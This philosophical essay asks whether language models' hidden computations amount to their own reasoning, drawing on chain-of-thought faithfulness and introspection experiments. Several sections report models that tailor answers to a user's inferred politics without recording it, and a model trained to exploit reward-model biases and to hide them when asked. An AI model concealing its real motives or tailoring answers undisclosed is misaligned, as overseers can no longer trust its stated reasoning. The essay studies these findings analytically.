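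Telling which answers a hint changed is also difficult. The keyword study counted every answer that matched a misleading hint. Suppose a model gets 20% of four-option questions wrong without a hint, and its errors are spread evenly across the three wrong options. Then about 7% of its answers would match the hint by chance, and a chain of thought that didn't mention the hint in those cases would be faithful. *CRoS* (2026) avoids most of this problem by using only questions the model answers correctly without the hint, and by not offering answer options.

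A newer paper, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies …* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 open-weight models with influences closer to those an assistant meets in ordinary use. Each model received questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's outlook, such as whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the outlook. It came either in the user's message or as the output of a software tool.

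The researchers checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer, since a model can mention someone's politics without saying that it will go along with them. They combined two rates:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the outlook × (1 − share of those whose chain of thought records the decision)

If half the answers follow the user's outlook and the chain of thought records the decision to do so in 40% of those, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers follow the outlook with no record of that decision in the chain of thought.

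All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the outlook than when they read a summary, and less often when the same words came from a tool instead of the user. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. When asked directly, each of the 11 models that the researchers checked identified the outlook more than 80% of the time, so inability to understand the material doesn't seem to explain the results.

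### Leaving something out and being unable to report it

A hint test shows what a model reports without being asked, which may be less than it can report, so omitting a hint doesn't establish that the model has no access to what influenced it. In the keyword study, in 55.4% of the cases where the answer matched a hint, the thinking contained a keyword but the final answer didn't. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never used a keyword in its final answers, although 93% of its chains of thought contained one. An inability to put the hint into words therefore doesn't explain why it left the hint out of its answers.

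Training can also teach a model not to report its motives. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so it didn't disclose them when asked. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, whatever the topic. When they suppressed this and related features, the chance that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to about 12%. Because the model had learned not to report its motive, its answers couldn't show whether it would otherwise have been able to.

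A model's activations can also contain information about a hint that the model doesn't report. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a finding that probes of a model's activations do as well as another model reading the whole chain of thought at predicting whether the first model will use a hint. But it is the researcher who uses the probe, and the model might be no more able to report the information about the hint's influence than the person looking at the mug is able to report disparity.

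Asking a model about its reasoning afterwards may not reveal its computations, because it can judge the written steps as an outsider would. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test in which models reread chains of thought they had written earlier, some containing blatant logical errors. In a separate conversation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 of its solutions in which people had confirmed such an error. This is meant to suggest that strong models are aware of making these errors, but Claude also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can recognize a bad argument when it rereads one, not that it noticed the error while writing.

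For some tasks, models do much of the computation in the chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that models tend to write faithful chains of thought when they need them to solve the problem, but sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model relies on its chain of thought by inserting errors into it and checking whether they affect what follows.

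*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reaches the much more sceptical conclusion that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning. It describes the chain as text that the model generates after, alongside or only partly through the computations behind the answer. This seems right about the cosine, but it is too strong as a general claim. If a model needs the written 940 and 141 to reach 1,081, then writing them down is part of how it multiplies, just as it is for a person working on paper. The written steps don't show how the model produced each line from the ones before. By Harman's account, the same is true when people work through a proof.

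### Concepts inserted into the activations

The failures so far are compatible with a model having access to *some* of its internal states. One such state may be whether a name is familiar. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about the invented name Michael Batkin, it replies that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for declining to answer are active by default, and that features for familiar people suppress them. When they strengthened the familiarity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. So its admission of ignorance depended on an internal state related to what it has learned.

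That is still some way from describing the state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspective:

- The description is accurate. The story about carrying the 1 fails here.
- It depends on the state, so that it would have been different if the state had been. A model that calls itself a neural network because its training taught it to say so fails this condition, though what it says is true.
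- The dependence is internal. A model that works out that it must be obsessed with bread by rereading its own replies doesn't meet this condition.
- The model registers that it is in the state before it reports it. If activations for "love" merely push it to finish "I am thinking about" with "love", it has noticed nothing.

The study cites earlier work suggesting that models can identify tendencies they acquired in training. Such a result is hard to interpret because of the second condition. Suppose developers train a model on examples in which it always picks the riskier of two bets, and it then describes itself as bold. The description may depend on whatever makes the model pick risky bets. But the training might instead have made bold-sounding words more likely in general. The description and the choices would then both result from the training, without either depending on the other.

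The researchers tested for dependence directly by inserting concepts into the activations of several Claude models. For "bread", they recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for requests about other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents bread. They told the model that they might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added these numbers to its activations in one layer as it replied.

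In tests with 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing anything that could reveal the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

Injecting the same concepts didn't increase the model's rate of yes answers to unrelated questions, which is evidence against the injection simply making it more likely to answer yes to anything. The injection may instead have made the model more likely to write about bread, and claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to do so. To test this, the researchers ran a version in which the model could write about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

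The access is unreliable, however, and seems to depend on knowing what to look for. When the researchers didn't explain the set-up and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even with the full explanation, it failed about four times out of five. When it succeeded, it may have made up other parts of its reply, such as its description of the thought as overly intense.

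In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues later found that models detect injected concepts across many different prompts, again without false alarms. The models do this best when playing the assistant character. In the earlier study, models that had only learned to predict text did no better than chance after the researchers accounted for false alarms.

### Reporting a state without reporting where it came from

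Another experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether a model can tell if it meant to say a word. The researchers showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but they wrote the reply themselves, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. When they also added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended. This didn't happen if they added the representation only after the reply.

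The model therefore seems to use an earlier internal state to judge whether it meant to say something. But it also made up a reason why the sentence had reminded it of bread, when in fact the researchers had inserted the concept of bread into that state. It had some access to the state but apparently none to the process that produced it.

In the addition example, the model misdescribed its own process without any outside interference. That example therefore avoids the objection that nobody could be expected to detect a cause as unusual as outside interference. A person might also invent a story if a surgeon's electrode made her think of bread.

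A model's report can identify the right state without showing that the model has access to it. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances and explained that her symptoms pointed to preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

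The model's explanation therefore named a state that did affect its answer. It left out that pregnancy contributed much more to the diagnosis than the headache, and that the model had also represented gallbladder disease as a possibility. And since any medical textbook connects these symptoms with preeclampsia, the model could have written the same explanation without using the state at all. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) recommends altering activations to find out whether a model uses them, as with the Othello network. The same method can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states. The researchers altered the represented diagnosis and saw the *answer* change. To show access, they would also have to show that the explanation changes, and not just because the model has read its new answer.

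### Whether such reports are introspection

In *Missing the Subject*, the philosopher Zakharova argues that language models don't introspect, even when their reports are reliable. One of her arguments is about the evidence behind the reports. Following the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, she holds that introspection must be immune to the error of being right that something is true of someone but wrong about who that is. Someone who feels a pain can't make this error, but someone who sees a torn sleeve in a shop mirror may think her own coat is torn when the coat is another customer's.

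She thinks language models lack it because they judge their own states from text that anyone could read. Her example is an experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan in which a model estimated its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words. The model might have inferred the temperature from how wild its text was, and it could have done the same with another system's text.

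This is a good objection to the temperature experiment. It works less well against the injected concepts, since nothing in the text mentioned bread. When Opus 4.1 named the right concept straight away, it must have been relying on something other than public evidence. That removes Zakharova's reason for denying the immunity that Shoemaker described, though it may not amount to that immunity.

Zakharova also objects to what Comsa and Shanahan call a "lightweight" account of introspection. On the version that François Kammerer and Keith Frankish defend, a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. She argues that this would include many self-regulating systems that obviously don't introspect. Kammerer and Frankish can reply that a laptop that measures its temperature and slows down when it gets too hot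 doesn't meet their definition, because temperature isn't a mental state. But to apply the definition to a language model, they need to know which of its states are mental, and the experiments with injected concepts don't settle that. The fourth condition in Anthropic's study is stricter than the lightweight account, and the researchers acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence that any model meets it.

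Zakharova's most basic argument is that a language model has no lasting subject to do the introspecting. She cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch's observation that each step of a conversation is a separate event, and that different steps may take place in different data centres. The experiment with "bread" suggests at least some continuity between these steps, since what the model said about its reply depended on its activations from before the reply. It's also unclear how much continuity introspection needs, because a person with severe amnesia can still tell that her head hurts.

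Her comparison with a fictional diary is harder to answer. A character isn't introspecting, however convincing their diary is, because only the author exists. Suppose the author has a headache while writing, and as a result the character complains of one. A careful reader might learn to detect the author's headaches from the diary. The diary would then depend on a real internal state, but the character still wouldn't have a headache or be aware of one. When Claude reports an injected thought, the words belong to the assistant character and the altered activations belong to the network. If those are different subjects, the experiments show that the character's words can carry information about the network's state, but not that either is aware of a state of its own.

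## Whether hidden computations give a machine learning system reasons

People can have reasons they aren't aware of. An employer might turn down an applicant because of her accent, for example, without realizing it. So a model's inability to report a computation doesn't show that the computation gives it no reasons. The computation may still fail other tests proposed for people. Those tests are in one way easier to apply to machines, because researchers can alter a machine's internal states and see what changes.

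I will compare three cases. The first two involve Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024. It adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum and separately finding its last digit, and it names the capital of the state containing Dallas partly by representing Texas. The third case is an image classifier, a network that takes in a picture's pixels and outputs only a label, such as "dog".

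### Addition, Dallas and a picture of a dog

The addition fails the test of reportable access, since the model's explanation, that it carried the 1, is wrong. The addition is more integrated than one might expect. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to supply the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It answered 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the answer became 1998.

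The feature therefore contributes to answers about quite different subjects, which a speaker's stored rule of grammar doesn't do. But this is reuse of a step, like the viewer's visual system finding edges in mugs, faces and trees, which nobody takes to show that she has beliefs about edges. Better evidence would be that the result of a sum can combine with other information. There is a little evidence that it can. When Claude completes "(4 + 5) * 3", it represents the 9 and uses it to reach 27. But this example stays within arithmetic, and nobody has shown that a hidden total would also affect, say, the model's advice about whether someone can afford a coat.

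The Texas step looks more like a premise. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the features for naming a capital were suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The state and the request for its capital therefore contribute separately to the answer. One of the Texas features also responds to texts about the state's law and government, so it probably has uses beyond questions about capitals.

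It is harder to find anything in the model that amounts to taking Texas to support Austin. As Millière and Buckner point out, if reasoning requires beliefs and language models have none, then they can't reason, whatever steps they go through. If they do have beliefs, the Dallas case seems to combine the two ways in which the commuters came to believe that it had rained. The route through Texas depends on which state is in question, as the first commuter's belief depended on the wet street. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin may be no better than the second commuter's word-game association. Replacing Texas with California changed the answer, so the information about the state outweighed the association. This shows that the answer depends on the represented state, but not that anything in the model regards the state as *supporting* the answer.

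Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would accept a built-in rule as an implicit form of taking, but the rule has to concern the form of thoughts and not their subject. The step from Texas to Austin depends on a particular fact about Texas. Millière and Buckner describe a network that does better by this standard. Researchers trained it on short symbolic programs, and it learned to follow chains of assignments, such as from "a = 5" and "b = a" to the value of b, regardless of which letters and numbers appeared. Models trained on ordinary text are less tidy. They can develop a general mechanism for syllogisms, but conflicting knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it. (People are also more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.)

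For Harman, the process must also play the right functional role, which is to make a system's attitudes fit together better. The Texas state has something like grounds, since it depends on the mention of Dallas, and it provides something like grounds for the answer. But adjustment in the other direction seems to be missing. The jurors in the simulated trials changed their opinions of witnesses to fit their verdicts, whereas in a single pass through a language model, later layers can't revise what earlier layers have computed. The model might still reconsider over a longer conversation. If a user told it that Austin was wrong and it then checked which state Dallas was in, the exchange would fit Harman's description much better than the single answer.

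The image classifier fails nearly every test. It can't report how it reached a label. Some of its internal states may respond to fur and contribute to the labels "cat" and "bear" as well as "dog", but they contribute only to labels, and the classifier has no other attitudes that a label could fit with. It is rather like the viewer's visual system without the viewer. If an engineer connected it to an assistant that planned walks for pets, the label could become a premise for the larger system, but the pixel processing would still be only the source of that premise.

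| | Adding 36 and 59 | The capital for Dallas | Labelling a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the system report the process? | No, it describes another method | Not established | No |
| Does the intermediate state have other uses? | Yes, in calculations | Probably some | Only for other labels |
| Does anything amount to taking? | No good evidence | No good evidence | No |
| Does the process play Harman's role? | Slightly | In part | No |

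### A right answer by luck

Harman thought that judgements about knowledge could reveal a person's hidden reasoning, because reasoning that essentially involves a false conclusion can't give anyone knowledge. In an invented example that applies his method to the Dallas case, a model learned from mostly accurate text, but two unrelated mistakes led it to represent Dallas as being in Oklahoma and Austin as the capital of Oklahoma. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", because the errors cancel out. If she asks about Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma, it also answers "Austin".

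Most people would probably deny that this model knows the answer about Dallas, and Harman's principle can explain why, provided that the false step was essential. In a machine, researchers could check this by suppressing the representation of Oklahoma. If the model then named some other capital, its correct answer had depended on the mistake. If it still said "Austin", a direct connection between the two cities might have been enough. Harman could then treat the model like the man with the false theory of barometers, who had a second line of reasoning without the false step, but only if the direct connection is a line of reasoning. A tendency for two names to occur together hardly seems to be one.

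Even if the false step was essential, that doesn't show it was the model's own. If a pocket calculator with two faults displayed the right total by luck, we wouldn't trust it, but we wouldn't suppose that it had inferred anything either. Goldman's approach also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve inference, namely that the model can't tell the cases in which "Austin" is right from those in which it is wrong. The false step would keep a user who believed the answer from knowing it, as with a friend's mistaken testimony, even though the step was no part of her reasoning.

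Harman's method therefore has the same weakness here as it did with the candle and the mirrors. He had to infer people's hidden steps from the verdict, whereas here we stipulated the steps, and doing so still didn't settle whose they were.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a real error that is a little closer to a person's mistake. They found some evidence that Claude once made up an answer about an author's papers because the author's name was familiar and the model wrongly "guessed" that it could name one. If the paper it named had been the author's, the answer would have been right by luck. The false step concerns what the model knows, which makes it more tempting to call the step the model's own but does not establish that it is. A state can be about a system without being an attitude of that system, just as a fuel gauge's reading is about the car but is not the car's belief.

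### A chain of thought as an argument

Harman would be cautious about using a chain of thought to settle the matter, even though it states premises and draws a conclusion from them. He uses "reasoning" for a process, not for its product, such as something written down. A chain of thought is text, with steps in an order that a reader can follow. In his terms, it is most like an argument that someone makes to other people or only imagines making.

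Harman also mentions the suggestion that people sometimes think about morality by looking for actions they could justify to others. They would then be reasoning internally, perhaps unconsciously, about an external argument. This describes surprisingly well how Claude worked backwards from the user's answer to the cosine problem. The hidden computation selected a step for the argument, and the argument didn't determine the answer.

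In other cases the text does more than justify an answer. Millière and Buckner note that writing intermediate steps lets models solve some problems they can't solve in a single pass, because each step depends on the one before, so an external argument can also be part of the reasoning. But they also cite evidence that models can do better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains of thought. In such cases the text may help produce the answer without giving a reason for it.

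So we need to know whether the *content* of the written steps affects the answer. If someone changes a correct 141 in the working to 151 and the total rises by 10, the model is using the number in that line. If the total stays the same, the line may be there only for the reader, or the model may have detected the error. The written number is a good candidate for the model's reason for its answer only in the first case.

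A further complication is that software can select a model's words arbitrarily. Harman observes that someone with two equally good routes may choose one arbitrarily, but that an onlooker shouldn't arbitrarily believe she took one rather than the other. Suppose a model gives equal probability to "the witness is reliable" and "the witness is unreliable", and the software happens to pick the first. That may be an acceptable way to choose a sentence, but it is a poor way to form a belief. The rest of the chain may still build on that premise, which then influences the conclusion even though the model had no more reason to write it than its opposite.

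### What reason a classifier has

An image classifier states no premises or rule, so any reason for its answer must lie elsewhere. In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni drew on statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well methods that learn from examples do on new cases. In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), they propose that justifying such a method involves assessing its reliability, meaning how likely its conclusions are to be correct.

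A simple method is to choose, from some class of rules, the one that makes the fewest errors on the examples. A toy version shows why the class matters. Suppose pictures differ in only two ways: the animal has a long or short snout, and pointed or floppy ears. There are four possible combinations and so 2⁴ = 16 rules for saying which are dogs. The examples are:

- long snout, pointed ears: dog
- long snout, floppy ears: dog
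- short snout, pointed ears: not a dog

The next picture shows an animal with a short snout and floppy ears. If all 16 rules are allowed, two fit every example but disagree about the new picture, so the examples give no reason to choose either label. If the class instead contains only the six rules that use at most one feature, including "everything is a dog" and "nothing is a dog", then only "dogs have long snouts" fits, and the method labels the animal "not a dog".

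The theory measures the flexibility of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Here it is 4 for the sixteen rules and 2 for the six. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that if this number is finite, then with enough data the chosen rule will very probably do almost as well on new cases as the best rule in the class. The simplest version of the theory requires the new cases to come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Even the best rule in the class may be a bad one, and the toy classifier is wrong if the new animal is a pug.

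Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, objects to saying that machine learning systems learn rules. He says that, on the standard interpretation, the connection weights in a neural network encode statistical patterns rather than generalisations. Inference can also go straight from cases to cases. Bertrand Russell argued that if we know only that certain men have died, we do better to infer directly that Socrates will die than to infer it from "all men are mortal", because the general claim is less likely to be true.

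In *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, Harman and Kulkarni (2009) reply that a network with fixed weights does specify a rule, because it assigns a classification to every possible input. The disagreement seems to be partly about the word "rule". A network can conform to a rule without containing a statement of it, as Fodor said of computers.

Harman and Kulkarni answer that the examples, together with the features of the new case, provide evidential support for the classification. That is a good account of why someone has reason to accept the label, but it is less clear that the classifier has that reason. The trained network usually no longer contains the pictures it learned from, only weights that they helped to determine. This needn't be decisive, since Helmholtz thought that forgotten experiences could supply the major premise of an inference, and people often keep a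 belief after forgetting their evidence for it. But the classifier, unlike these people, seems to have no belief for the examples to support.

### Explaining an answer

Fodor thought that whether a computation is someone's own could matter to lawyers and moral philosophers without mattering to psychologists. Likewise, the fact that a computation isn't a machine's own may matter for some purposes and not for others.

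Whether a hidden computation gives the model a reason matters little for explaining an output. The representation of Texas helped to cause the answer "Austin" whether it was a belief of the model, a state of one of its parts or neither. By Fodor's undemanding standard, this causal role is enough to make the information available to the system.

Looking for a single reason can make an explanation worse. The model that researchers trained to exploit reward models' biases had also learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found that most of the push towards chocolate came from a habit that the training had attached to recipes in general. The features for reward models' biases contributed only weakly, yet suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". An explanation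 should mention both causes, since saying only that the model answered "chocolate" to please a reward model would leave out the larger one.

Thagard thinks that inductive inference should aim at understanding as well as reliability. Someone who has seen many drunk people can classify a staggering man as drunk, but to explain his staggering she also needs to know that alcohol impairs control of movement. Similarly, a classifier's examples may show that the label "dog" is probably right without showing what in the picture produced that label.

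### Deciding whether to rely on it

A person deciding whether to trust a classifier needs to know how often it is right about cases like hers. Suppose it labels 98% of daytime pictures correctly but only 60% of nighttime ones. It will be right 96.1% of the time if 5% of the pictures are taken at night, but only 79% of the time if half are. The system's computations and its reasons, if it has any, are the same in both settings. Harman and Kulkarni add that some errors do more harm than others, so she may want to minimise the expected harm rather than just the number of mistakes.

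Fodor was discussing psychology when he allowed us to ignore whether computations belong to the system itself, but the same seems to apply when a user is deciding whether to trust a machine learning system. She needs a reason of her *own* to trust it, and its track record can be that reason. Thagard similarly favours judging medical treatments by controlled trials over relying on doctors' unsystematic clinical experience. A system's track record is often a much better reason to trust it than a convincing chain of thought.

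Knowing about the hidden process can still help show where the record will be misleading. The model may have worked out the year 1995 in the *Polymer* citation from the volume number, though a reader might suppose it remembered the article. In that case, it could give the wrong year for a journal that once published two volumes in a year. Similarly, questions only about Dallas would never reveal the mistakes in the imagined model that puts Dallas in Oklahoma.

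A system's reliability doesn't always justify acting on its output. Harman and Kulkarni note that using statistical reasoning to decide guilt at a trial is legally problematic, even if it is useful elsewhere. A defendant might reasonably object to a conviction based only on a classifier's accurate record with other people.

### Holding someone responsible

Fodor thought ownership did matter for responsibility. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a short forum post, argues that people used to treat the ability to give reasons as a sign that someone could answer for what they did, and that nobody noticed these were separate abilities because they always came together. Language models can produce reasons, so we now have to check separately whether there is anyone to hold responsible.

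One reply to the post argues that a language model can't make amends or bear a penalty, and that it has no continuing existence as a coherent thing. Another says that talk of what models want is a useful metaphor, like talk of a table's legs, and shouldn't be taken literally. A deployed assistant with saved notes does have some continuity, but continuity alone doesn't make it answerable, and the notes alone wouldn't make a penalty matter to it.

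Philosophers disagree about how much agency these systems have. Millière and Buckner describe Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's argument that if a model really answers questions, we are justified in attributing to it the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. Some systems built on language models arguably do this. But he thinks having desires also requires using goals in practical reasoning and acquiring a coherent set of them through learning, and most such systems get their goals from designers. Leonard Dung thinks agency comes in degrees along several dimensions, and rates language models low on autonomy.

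None of these views implies that a model is responsible for its answers. Young children answer questions, pursue goals and want things, yet we don't hold them fully responsible. Conversely, the employer was responsible even though he couldn't report the inference that led him to reject the applicant. Blaming him is appropriate partly because the doubt about her competence was his, and partly because he can come to recognise it, apologise and treat the next applicant differently.

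Suppose a firm uses a model that rates job applicants lower because of their accents, but whose explanations mention only a lack of experience. We may be unable to say whether accent was the model's reason. But the firm chose to use the model and could have tested it by submitting the same application with different accents. To blame the firm for not doing this, we need to know what affected the ratings and what its managers could have found out, and neither depends on whether the model made an inference of its own.
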